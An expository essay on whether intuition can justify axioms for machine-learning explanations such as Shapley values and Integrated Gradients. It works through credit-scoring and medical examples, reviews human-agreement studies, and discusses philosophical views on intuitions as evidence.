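# Can intuitive plausibility justify axioms for explanations across different real-world contexts?

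## What is an axiom for explanations?

An axiom for explanations is a general condition that every acceptable explanation of a machine-learning model's output, or every acceptable method of producing such explanations, must meet. A typical axiom is that an explanation should give no credit to information that never affects the output. Researchers use axioms to compare explanation methods, to reject some of them, and to argue that one method is better founded than its rivals. They often defend the axioms themselves by calling them natural, desirable or intuitive. It is unclear how well this defence justifies the axioms, particularly when a bank or a hospital acts on the explanation.

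A predictive model is a function that takes the recorded facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction. A lender's model might take an applicant's income and credit history and return a score. A hospital's might take blood pressure and test results and return the probability of a stroke. We write a case with $d$ features as a list $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and the model's output as a number $f(x)$. Developers fit the model $f$ to past data. The result can be a short sum that anyone can check by hand, or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers that nobody can follow by reading it.

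People faced with such a model ask which features mattered and by how much. A feature attribution assigns each feature a number, positive if the feature pushed the prediction up and negative if it pushed it down. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that these numbers always depend on a comparison with a baseline, which may be an average person, a blank image or a row of zeros. The attribution divides the difference between the prediction for the case being explained and the prediction for the baseline among the features.

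People want explanations of a model's decisions for different reasons. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) borrows a list of reasons from the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. Some people hold that respect for a person's dignity requires explaining decisions about them. Some want a refused applicant to learn how to get a different answer next time, which the literature calls recourse. Others want to see the model's rules so that the public can debate whether they are fair. An auditor belongs to this last group and may be looking for a proxy, a feature that carries information about another because the two are correlated, as when a postcode tracks race. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that when a network predicts a disease from a scan, showing the doctor which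 part of the image drove the prediction would help the doctor judge the model's strengths and weaknesses. Lenders deal with applicants who want reasons and with legislators who have taken up the cause of people affected by automated decisions (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024, *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*).

Nobody has a set of correct attributions to check a method against. If an attribution looks odd, either the model or the attribution method may be responsible, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to tell the two apart. So they turned to axioms. The word has a weaker sense here than in school geometry, because an axiom for explanations is a proposed requirement that others can reject. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, an encyclopedia article on the branch of economics where many of these axioms began,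 describes axioms as abstract principles that one would like a solution to satisfy. Sundararajan and colleagues call them "desirable characteristics".

### The Shapley value and its four axioms

The best-known set of axioms comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups divide what they earn together. A game consists of a set of players $N$ and a value function $v$, which gives the amount $v(S)$ that each subset $S$ of the players can earn by itself. The empty subset earns nothing. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley works through an example in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), with some landless peasants and a landlord who owns a cornfield. The peasants can grow nothing without the field, and the landlord does not work, but together they bring in a crop. The problem is to decide how much of the crop is due to each of them.

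Shapley's method is to imagine the players arriving one at a time, in random order. A player who arrives when the subset $S$ is already there raises the earnings from $v(S)$ to $v(S \cup \{i\})$, and the difference is that player's marginal contribution. The Shapley value of player $i$ is the marginal contribution averaged over all orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

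Here $d$ is the number of players, $|S|$ the number in $S$, and $d!$ the number of possible orders. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the players and the prediction as the earnings. The number $v(S)$ is what the model would predict if it had only the features in $S$, minus the baseline. The axioms don't specify what it means for a model to lack a feature, so researchers must choose a definition. Four axioms apply to the rule $\phi$ that assigns credit to the features.

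- Completeness, which economists call efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole amount, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N)$. For a model, $v(N)$ is the prediction minus the baseline prediction.
- The null-player axiom, also called dummy: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every subset $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$. A feature that never changes the value of any subset gets zero.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every subset $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$. Two features that always contribute equally get equal attributions.
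- Additivity: $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$ for any two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players. If a lender adds the scores of two models, the attributions for the total are the sums of the attributions for each. Some authors state a slightly stronger version, linearity, which also allows for weights on the two games.

Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, proved that the average given by the formula is the only rule that satisfies these conditions. His original list had three axioms, which he introduced as "having simple intuitive interpretations". Sobolev sets out this version in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. One axiom there covers both completeness and the null player: if only the members of some group $T$ ever make a difference, they divide exactly $v(T)$ among themselves.

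Shapley's theorem covered superadditive games, in which two separate groups never lose by joining forces. Features can violate this condition, since adding an applicant's missed payments to the information a model has can lower the score. Dubey (1975), *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, extends the theorem to all games and is therefore more useful for attribution. Both versions concern a rule that applies to a whole class of games. Neither identifies the right way to divide the payoff of a single game considered alone, and the additivity axiom would have no meaning there, because it compares how a rule divides the payoffs of different games.

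### A credit score worked through

Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant 500 points and gives one applicant, Dana, 560. The 60-point difference has to be explained by two features, income (A) and credit history (B). With only Dana's income filled in, the score is 30 points above the average, so $v(A) = 30$. With only her credit history filled in, it is 10 above, so $v(B) = 10$. With both, it is 60 above, so $v(AB) = 60$. Together the features add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because the model gives a bonus for combining a good income with a clean record. There is no obvious reason to credit the bonus to one feature rather than the other.

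If income comes first, it adds 30 points and credit history then adds the remaining 30. If credit history comes first, it adds 10 and income adds 50. Averaging over the two orders gives income $(30 + 50)/2 = 40$ and credit history $(30 + 10)/2 = 20$. These add up to 60, as completeness requires.

Now let the lender also store the brand of Dana's phone (C), which the model never uses. Adding C to any subset leaves its value where it was. There are now six orders, C adds nothing in any of them, and so C gets 0. Income comes before credit history in three of the six and adds 30, and comes after it in the other three and adds 50, so its average is still 40. The subset formula gives the same result, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 for the four subsets that income can join:

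$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(30) + \tfrac{1}{6}(50) + \tfrac{1}{6}(30) + \tfrac{1}{3}(50) = 40$$

To illustrate additivity, suppose the lender adds a second model, a bonus score in which income alone is worth 10 points, credit history alone 10, and both together 20. Each feature gets 10 of those points. In the combined game, income alone is worth 40, credit history alone 20, and both together 80. Averaging over the two orders gives income 50 and credit history 30, the same as adding 10 to each of the earlier figures.

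The four axioms exclude other ways of dividing Dana's 60 points. Each alternative rule below is simple to state and breaks only one axiom.

| Rule | Income | Credit history | Phone brand | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 40 | 20 | 0 | none |
| Each feature gets what it is worth alone | 30 | 10 | 0 | completeness |
| All features share equally | 20 | 20 | 20 | null player |
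| Features are added in one fixed order, income first | 30 | 30 | 0 | symmetry |
| Features that ever make a difference share equally | 30 | 30 | 0 | additivity |

The rules in the last two rows give Dana the same numbers but break different axioms. The fixed-order rule breaks symmetry in other games. If income and credit history were each worth 10 alone and 60 together, income would get 10 and credit history 50, although the two contribute identically. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives up symmetry on purpose, to put causes ahead of their effects, such as age ahead of education. It shows that averaging over any chosen weighting of the orders keeps the other three axioms. The equal-shares rule is close to one that Kumar and colleagues use to find out what additivity contributes. It gives the same credit to every feature that matters at all, and it breaks only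 additivity.

Dana's example also illustrates roughly why only one rule satisfies all the axioms. The game splits into three simpler ones, which award 30 points for income alone, 10 for credit history alone, and a bonus of 20 that requires both. In the first game, every feature except income is a null player, so completeness gives income all 30 points. In the second, credit history gets all 10 for the same reason. In the third, the two features are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give them 10 each. By additivity, income gets 30 + 10 = 40 points in the original game and credit history gets 10 + 10 = 20. Any game can be split this way, sometimes with negative pieces, so the axioms always determine each feature's share.

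The sum gets longer with more features because an exact calculation needs the value of all $2^d$ subsets. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. SHAP, the family of methods that popularized Shapley values for explaining predictions, therefore uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model or samples the subsets.

### Other axioms, for networks, rules and counterfactuals

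Some axioms come from outside game theory. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote theirs for deep networks, where explanations often start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. They called two axioms fundamental.

The first is sensitivity. If the case and the baseline differ in exactly one feature, and the predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail this requirement. For example, the output of a network with one feature, $x$, might rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stay flat after that. For a case at $x = 2$ and a baseline at $x = 0$, the feature accounts for the whole change in output, but its attribution is zero because the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero.

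The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for two networks that return the same output for every input, even if they differ inside. If two programmers build the same scoring function in different ways, Dana should not get different explanations for the same score. Two methods of the time, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer, and both break this axiom. Methods that use only inputs and outputs satisfy it, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among them.

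Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues built to satisfy both, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the case $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat-topped example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full change in output. The method also satisfies completeness, linearity, a version of symmetry, and a counterpart of the null-player axiom. The paper calls this counterpart sensitivity (b), and it requires that a feature get zero if the function does not depend on it. Later work added other conditions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) explains one of them, affine scale invariance,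 which requires that a change of units, such as from dollars of income to thousands of dollars, not change the attributions if the model is adjusted to match.

Many explanations contain no attributions. A rule-like explanation names facts about the case that are enough to settle the decision. For example, an income of $20,000 may be enough for a refusal, whatever else is on the file. Amgoud and colleagues list ten axioms for explanations of this kind when a method works from a sample of cases. Feasibility requires the explanation to consist of facts that are true of the case. Validity requires that no case in the sample with those facts got a different decision. Success requires at least one explanation for every question, and irreducibility rules out superfluous facts. Coherence rules out pairs of explanations that could both apply to one case but imply different decisions. Suppose a method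 explains one person's refusal by an income of $20,000 and another person's approval by a record without missed payments. A third person could have both, and the two explanations would then imply that the lender both refuses and approves this person.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) give the example of Alice, who earns $20,000 and would have qualified for a loan at $35,000. Their nine axioms again include success, along with non-triviality (an explanation may not be empty) and novelty (it may contain only values that the case does not have). An income of $35,000 satisfies novelty but violates another of the nine, feasibility, which allows only values that the case does have. Only an empty explanation can satisfy both. Amgoud and Cooper assign the two axioms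 to different types of counterfactual rather than treating the conflict as a defect in either. Feasibility suits explanations that identify which of Alice's present circumstances would have to be different, and novelty suits those that tell her what to have instead. Another axiom, equivalence, requires that all cases with the same decision get the same explanations. It is meant for explanations of how the model treats a whole class of cases, and would be a strange requirement for letters to individual applicants.

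### Three claims about an axiom

Saying that a method "satisfies the axioms" can suggest three separate claims, only one of which can be settled by proof.

The first claim is that the method meets the condition. Sarpong and Commey call a claim of this kind "a theorem about the method", and they are right that it holds for every dataset and model within the theorem's assumptions. For example, we can confirm that Dana's phone brand gets zero by checking the six orders. But the theorem applies to exact Shapley values, and software that samples only a fraction of the subsets returns an estimate, which has errors.

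A second claim is that the axiom is plausible, meaning that on reflection it seems like something a good explanation should do. The support for this is often an intuition, a judgement that something seems true or right, which a person makes without deriving it from other beliefs. Algebra about the Shapley value cannot confirm or refute that judgement, and a loan officer or a refused applicant may not share it. Specialists also do not find all four of Shapley's axioms equally compelling. Serrano thinks additivity has the least normative content and describes it as a mathematical convenience that keeps the calculation simple. Plausibility also seems unable to decide some cases. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and a case of $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, the feature that sets the minimum.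 The Shapley value gives each feature one half, since neither raises the output without the other. Both methods meet completeness, symmetry and the null-player condition here, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that the choice between the two results is "somewhat subjective".

Another claim is that the axiom is right for a given use, which depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness clearly desirable where people use the model's score as a number, as when an insurer sets a premium from credit features. They contrast this with models that only have to pick the most likely label. The null-player axiom, which gives zero to a feature the model ignores, may also suit some uses better than others. An applicant who wants a better score loses nothing from that zero. But if the model ignores race and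 relies on postcode, which is correlated with race, a zero for race correctly describes what the model computes and could still give an auditor the wrong impression of whom the model disadvantages. Kumar and colleagues find that some researchers want explanations to include this indirect influence, while others think it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model does not use.

Kumar and colleagues also give a small example in which the first claim is beyond dispute but the third still fails. A model has one feature and returns $2 - (x - 1)^2$, so the output is highest at $x = 1$ and falls on either side. The average output over the population is 0. A person at $x = 1$ gets 2, and since there is only one feature, completeness alone fixes its attribution at +2. Suppose this person wants a higher output, sees the large positive attribution, and knows that $x = 1$ is already somewhat above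 average. They would naturally conclude that they should increase $x$, but any increase would lower the output.

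## How do authors argue from intuition to an axiom?

Researchers who propose axioms for explanations usually prove at length that some method satisfies them, but give only a sentence or two on why a good explanation should satisfy them. Some borrow the axiom from the theory of fair division, and some call it desirable without further argument. Others give an example in which breaking the axiom looks absurd, or report that members of the public gave the same answer as their method. Any of these reasons can make an axiom plausible in the setting its author has in mind. But an axiom covers every setting, so the argument also needs a premise that justifies extending it from that setting to the rest, and authors rarely state that premise.

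### Borrowing from fair division

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, turned to the Shapley value because of a fault in earlier methods, which measured how much the prediction changed when one feature at a time was hidden. They apply this approach to the logical expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1 if at least one of its two values is 1. If we hide either value, the other still guarantees a result of 1, so the method gives neither value any importance, which is plainly wrong.

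Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy is to look at every subset of the features. With both values hidden, and 0 and 1 equally likely, the result is 1 with probability 3/4. Revealing either value raises this probability to 1, a gain of 1/4, and revealing both gives the same gain. The separate gains add up to 1/2, so the interaction is 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. They split this interaction equally, since the features "can be treated as equally responsible for the interaction", and each value ends up with 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. They prove that splitting every interaction equally produces the Shapley value.

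Infinitely many other divisions are possible, so they turn to game theory for a reason to prefer this one. They describe Shapley's four axioms as "attempts at axiomatizing the notion of 'fairness'". They then explain what completeness, symmetry and the null-player axiom mean for features, and say that these three together guarantee that the contributions reveal every effect a feature has on the output. They give no such interpretation of additivity, although the uniqueness theorem depends on it.

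The three axioms do not support a claim that strong. The null-player axiom doesn't guarantee a nonzero value for a feature that has an effect. Suppose an applicant's income alone raises a score by 10 points, credit history alone raises it by 20, and the two together raise it by 10. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and subtracts 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0, the same as for the phone brand, which the lender's model never uses. The result reflects income's effects in the sense that they entered the calculation, but they cancelled out and nobody could recover them from the 0. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) quotes the 2010 claim and objects that it leads readers to expect the size of a Shapley value to track the feature's importance, which it does not always do.

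The argument from games to models depends on the premise that explaining a prediction is relevantly like dividing a payoff. When people earn money together, each has a claim on it, and an unequal reward for equal work wrongs somebody. Features such as income and credit history have no claims and aren't wronged by receiving too little. The axioms may still be right for explanations, but they would need a different justification, such as accuracy or usefulness to the reader. Splitting an interaction equally is also easier to accept for two interchangeable bits than for a cause and its effect, which is why Frye and colleagues gave up symmetry. Much of the field has inherited the premise. Sarpong and Commey trace attribution axioms to two traditions, one that began with Shapley and one with Integrated Gradients, and observe that many axioms in the second have direct counterparts in the first.

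Štrumbelj and Kononenko acknowledge that their method shows what a model has learned, whether or not it is true, and that it is less suited to models with several hundred features. They choose to give all values of a feature equal weight because they are "equally interested" in each one's contribution. They also admit that the usefulness and intuitiveness of explanations are more subjective than running time, and they illustrate these qualities with examples. In one, a model predicts that a patient's breast cancer will not recur, and the explanation gives a low number of positive lymph nodes as the main reason. Oncologists found this type of explanation "very useful". That is good evidence that doctors like to see signed contributions, but weak support for the axioms, because a method that violates one of them could have produced a similar chart.

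### Calling the axiom desirable

Many authors give no argument beyond an adjective. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, list efficiency, symmetry and a condition called monotonicity, and add: "Breaking any of these axioms would lead to potentially confusing behavior." They do not say whom it would confuse. A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and defended it with three "desirable properties". Local accuracy is completeness under another name. Missingness gives no credit to a feature that is absent from the case. Consistency is the old monotonicity condition, and it concerns what happens when one model $f$ gives way to another model $f'$. If

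$$f'(S \cup \{i\}) - f'(S) \ge f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \quad \text{for every subset } S,$$

then feature $i$ must not get a lower attribution under $f'$ than under $f$. In words, a feature that contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is known, must not lose credit.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have all three properties, which they call "a strong incentive" to use SHAP. They limit the theorem to explanations that add up one number per feature, and it applies only after someone has decided what a missing feature means. They do not similarly limit their claim that the properties are "desirable".

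Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, are more cautious. They propose ten axioms for explanations of why a model assigns a given class, such as "refused", and present them as properties that a reasonable explainer "could satisfy". They defend most of the axioms in a single sentence each. They justify Success, which requires that there always be an explanation, by saying that people need one, for example a customer whose loan application has failed. Explainability rules out empty explanations, which they say are "not recommended". Coreness allows an explanation to cite only facts shared by everyone who gets the decision.

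In Amgoud and Ben-Naim's own example, a college's admission rules, these three conflict. Nobody gets in without passing the entrance exam, so passing it is core to admission. Nothing is core to rejection, because some rejected candidates failed the exam while others passed it but lacked both good grades and work experience. An explainer restricted to core facts therefore cannot explain their rejection, which leaves them in the same position as the customer in the argument for success. Amgoud and Ben-Naim respond by no longer requiring every axiom to apply everywhere. Some of their axioms describe explanations that give sufficient reasons, and others describe explanations that give necessary ones. They also limit the theory to reasons that consist of feature values, and mostly to explainers that can consult every possible case, which they think is realistic for simple models such as decision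 trees. A family of explainers that works from a sample of cases violates six of the ten axioms.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) presents five axioms as "the minimal requirements that any explanation system in a high-stakes domain should satisfy".

- Process consistency: similar people from different protected groups must get similar explanations.
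- Counterfactual stability: a person's explanation must stay about the same if only a protected attribute, such as race or sex, changes.
- Distributional parity: the explanations given across one group must have about the same distribution as those given across another.
- Actionability symmetry: acting on an explanation, so as to turn a refusal into an approval, must cost each group about the same on average.
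- Epistemic accessibility: members of every group must be equally able to understand, contest and act on their explanations.

Popoola and Sheppard draw these axioms from existing fairness metrics and from the principle that explanations should not depend on the protected group when people's relevant features are the same. They illustrate this with two hypothetical loan applicants who differ only in their group. The lender approves both, but the explanations count debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other, which seems hard to justify.

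But the axioms go further than the example. The principle compares people who are alike in every relevant way, whereas distributional parity compares whole groups. If one group earns less on average, accurate explanations will cite low income more often in that group, which breaks distributional parity even if the explanations treat like people alike. Counterfactual stability assumes that the protected attribute is never relevant, which is a natural assumption for a loan but less so in a hospital. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a model of mortality risk in which men have a higher predicted risk than women, with the widest gap around age 60. An accurate explanation of a man's risk would say that his sex raised it, and the explanation for an otherwise identical woman would not.

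Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that little can meet their requirements. No existing metric measures epistemic accessibility, and they argue that methods which explain a finished model from its inputs and outputs can never certify that its reasoning is fair. Of the three types of system they compare, the best are models simple enough to read directly, and even these satisfy epistemic accessibility only in part. "Minimal" therefore expresses a judgement about what people are owed, not a standard that existing systems already meet. The argument for that judgement is mostly the example of the two loan applicants.

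Calling an axiom desirable without saying for whom assumes that its appeal does not depend on the model or the reader. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) gives a reason to doubt this: completeness and similar conditions match the natural behaviour of coefficients in linear models with independent features. Suppose a model adds 2 points for every $1,000 of income. An applicant who earns $10,000 more than average then gets 20 points for income, regardless of their other features, and the points for all the features add up to the difference from the average score. Completeness describes how this model works. In Dana's case, where 20 of the 60 points required both a good income and a clean record, the model contains no separate share for each feature, so completeness requires the method to assign shares that are not in the model. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*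 concludes that the ideal behind such axioms often fails to hold in the real world, but not that imposing them is always bad.

### Arguing from an example

An example gives readers something to check, and the best one for consistency is in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018). The paper compares two small decision trees that predict a patient's risk. Model A returns 80 if the patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 10 to Model A's result whenever the patient has a cough. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20 in Model A and 25 in Model B.

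They criticize the Saabas method, which follows a patient down the tree and credits each symptom with the change in average risk when the tree tests for it. For a patient with both fever and cough, Model A tests for fever first, which moves the average risk from 20 to 40, and then for cough, which moves it to 80. Model B tests for cough first, which moves the average risk from 25 to 50, and then for fever, which moves it to 90. The Shapley value averages each symptom's credit over both orders.

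| Method | Fever, Model A | Cough, Model A | Fever, Model B | Cough, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

The Saabas method gives cough less credit in Model B (25) than in Model A (40), even though cough matters more in Model B. Lundberg and colleagues consider this a fundamental flaw because it means readers cannot rely on the attributions to compare features.

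The two-tree example is a convincing argument against the Saabas method but a less convincing one for an axiom, because one example can refute a general claim but can't establish one. To extend the argument to all explanations, we have to assume that everyone who reads an explanation wants to compare features or models by their attributions. A developer choosing between two models does want that, but an applicant facing a single lender wants to know what to change, and may not care what the attributions would have been under a different model.

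Honegger's (2018) master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, proposes three axioms for comparing explanation methods. Honegger wrote it at a data-science consultancy whose clients wanted accurate models they could understand. Most researchers at the time compared explanations by giving people questionnaires. Honegger's axioms require only a measure of distance $d$ between two cases $x_a$ and $x_b$ and between their explanations $e_a$ and $e_b$.

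- Identity: identical cases must get identical explanations. If $d(x_a, x_b) = 0$, then $d(e_a, e_b) = 0$.
- Separability: cases that differ must get different explanations. If $d(x_a, x_b) > 0$, then $d(e_a, e_b) > 0$.
- Stability: similar cases must get similar explanations. For numerical predictions, one ranks the other cases by their distance from $x_a$ and their explanations by their distance from $e_a$, and the two rankings must be positively correlated.

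Honegger's illustrations include fraud detection and house prices. An explanation of a house's predicted price might attribute 50,000 to its size and 30,000 to its location. All three axioms sound right for houses. Two houses with the same recorded facts should get the same explanation, a much larger house should get a different one, and a slightly larger house should get nearly the same one.

Each judgement depends on an assumption about houses. Separability assumes that every recorded difference matters to the prediction, which is roughly true of the facts people record about houses but not of loan files, where two applicants who differ only in a feature the model ignores seem to deserve the same explanation. Stability assumes that the prediction changes gradually. If a fraud detector flags every payment above $10,000, payments of $9,999 and $10,001 are nearly identical but need quite different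 explanations. Identity assumes that the right explanation depends only on the case, not the reader. Honegger concedes elsewhere in the thesis that interpretability is partly subjective, and that a "good" explanation for one user may not be understandable to another. Even so, the thesis offers the framework as a basis for comparing explanation methods of any type.

*Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains how models read financial language, introduces a "diminishing marginal effect" axiom by observing that people enjoy each additional apple less. In the same way, it argues, replacing "stable" with "strong" in a financial text should add only a little to the attribution, because "stable" is already quite positive. The paper then acknowledges that the opposite pattern arises in some contexts and adds an axiom for increasing effects. One version of the Shapley value preserves both, so neither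 axiom can be a general truth about words or apples. They make sense only as requirements that the attributions follow whichever pattern the model has. That is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, but the apple example doesn't support it.

### Asking members of the public

Besides appealing to their own intuitions, Lundberg and Lee (2017) compared SHAP with the judgements of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They assumed that "good model explanations should be consistent with explanations from humans" who understand the model.

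In one task, 30 people saw a rule for a sickness score. The score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. Participants had to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1, because a symptom adds 5 when it comes first and takes away 3 when it comes second, and the Shapley value averages these two changes.

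In the other task, 52 people read a short story about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. One man got five questions right, another got four and the third got none, so they earned $5 together. Participants divided the credit for the money among the men. The Shapley value gives $3 to the man with five correct answers, because he adds $5 if he arrives before the man with four and $1 if he arrives after him, which averages to $3. The man with four adds either $4 or nothing, so he gets $2. The man with no correct answers gets nothing.

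Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer in each task with SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered versions of the case. They also included DeepLIFT in the profit-sharing task. They report "a much stronger agreement" between people and SHAP than between people and the other methods. *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE* (2023) reran the sickness comparison with an irrelevant third symptom, congestion. SHAP again matched the human pattern, giving positive values to fever and cough and zero to congestion, while LIME gave negative values to all three.

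Lundberg, Erion and Lee ran a similar study with 34 people in 2018, using Model A. They told participants that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80 because of fever and cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms as they saw fit. The most common answer was an equal split, which is the Shapley answer. Fewer people gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

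These results show that most people do not find SHAP's answers bizarre in simple cases, even though the method came from abstract axioms. However, the results do not show that people agree with one another, because the most common answer can come from a minority if the other answers are scattered. Even in the 2018 study, where the most common answer was an equal split between two symptoms, some participants preferred something else. Experiments on how people share rewards give a fuller picture of this disagreement.

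Matching an answer also doesn't confirm the axioms behind it. Any rule that treats the two symptoms alike and distributes the whole score will give 1 and 1 in the sickness task, and 30 and 30 for Model A. One such rule divides the total equally among all features that ever make a difference, which violates additivity. Only the profit-sharing task distinguishes this rule from the Shapley value, since equal shares would give the two successful men $2.50 each. But that task is about dividing money among people, where intuitions about fairness naturally apply, and those intuitions may not extend to the inputs of a model.

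The wording of the question matters too. Lundberg and Lee asked people to assign credit for the output, which suggests dividing up a total. LIME's negative numbers look wrong as shares of a total, but they are correct as a measure of how one symptom changes the score when the other is present. A patient with both symptoms has a score of 2 and would have a score of 5 without the cough, so the cough lowers the score by 3 when the patient has a fever. A doctor who wants to know how the score will change when the cough clears up needs the negative number. If Lundberg and Lee had asked participants that question, the most common answer might well have favoured LIME.

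The remaining premise is that agreement on small models carries over to large ones. Lundberg and Lee want explanations to match those of people who understand the model, but people can only understand models that are simple enough to hardly need explaining. We can test a ruler on known lengths before using it on unknown ones because length is a single quantity. The same argument doesn't work for "credit", because the sickness score already gives two defensible answers. *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE* sets a more demanding standard than the crowd's opinion, the judgement of experts. In its example, a model and a doctor who assess the same MRI scan should highlight the same features. This assumes that the model and the doctor reason alike. If the model reached its diagnosis from a mark left by the scanner, an explanation that agreed with the doctor would be wrong.

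## Can an intuition be evidence for an axiom?

Researchers who defend an axiom as intuitive treat the fact that it seems true as a reason to believe it. Philosophers have long argued over whether this is a good reason, partly because much of their own work appears to depend on the answer. Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, lists explanation, along with knowledge and right action, among the subjects on which intuitions serve as the primary evidence. Some philosophers defend this practice, some distrust it, and others deny that philosophers rely on intuitions at all.

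### Seeming true and being true

Bealer (1996), in *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*, defends intuitions as evidence. On his account, having an intuition means that something seems true on reflection, which is different from believing it. He believes many theorems because he has seen the proofs, although they seem to him neither true nor false. It also still seems to him that every condition determines a set, though he knows that this assumption, called the naive comprehension axiom, is false. The condition "is not a member of itself" leads to a contradiction. If the resulting set $R$ is a member of itself, it fails the condition, so it is not a member. If it is not a member, it meets the condition, so it is. Bealer compares his intuition to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines still looks longer after we have measured them. An axiom can evidently still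 seem true to people who have seen it disproved.

Bealer thinks intuitions are still evidence, just as eyesight is evidence despite illusions. Suppose a driver passes thousands of white poodles that look like sheep from the road, and believes there is a sheep in the field. By chance there is one, hidden among the poodles. The driver's belief is true and justified, but it seems obvious that the driver doesn't know there is a sheep. Philosophers take this intuition to refute the old theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

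Anyone who wants to discard such judgements and keep only observation needs a reason, and Bealer argues that the usual ones fail. A person's intuitions about concrete cases are mostly consistent, other people largely share the elementary ones, and observation seldom contradicts them. A theory based only on observation might give us no reason to trust intuition, just as a theory based only on sight might give us no reason to trust touch. To discard intuition on these grounds, we would first have to judge that observation is the more basic source, and Bealer thinks that judgement would itself be an intuition.

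Bealer argues that intuitions are reliable because of what it takes to understand a concept. On his account, someone who fully understands a concept can tell how it applies, at least in good conditions, though people may only approach those conditions by working together over generations. *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy* objects that even if this account of concepts is right, it doesn't follow that we can answer philosophy's central questions by reflecting on our intuitions.

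Even if Bealer is right, his defence gives limited help to someone proposing an axiom for explanations. He gives the most weight to intuitions about concrete cases and far less to theoretical ones, and an axiom is a theoretical claim. So if an axiom seems right in general but gives a result that seems plainly wrong for one loan applicant, he would give more weight to the judgement about the applicant. He also defends only intuitions that something is necessarily true. We expect a house to fall if somebody digs away the ground beneath it, but we can imagine it staying up, so this isn't an intuition in his sense. "An explanation may not cite a fact that is false of the case" might qualify. Lundberg and Lee's remark that breaking their axioms could confuse people does not, because it is a prediction about readers, and a survey would be better evidence for it than intuition.

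### Whose intuitions count?

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, trust intuitions much less. They consider methods that start from spontaneous judgements about cases and end with rules for how people ought to reason. Their objection doesn't depend on how a method gets from one to the other. If people start with significantly different intuitions, they end up with significantly different rules. We can imagine a group whose intuitions differ from ours and endorse the group's own ways of reasoning. The normativity problem, as they call it, is why anyone should follow the rules that come from our intuitions rather than theirs. They also report surveys suggesting that such groups exist.

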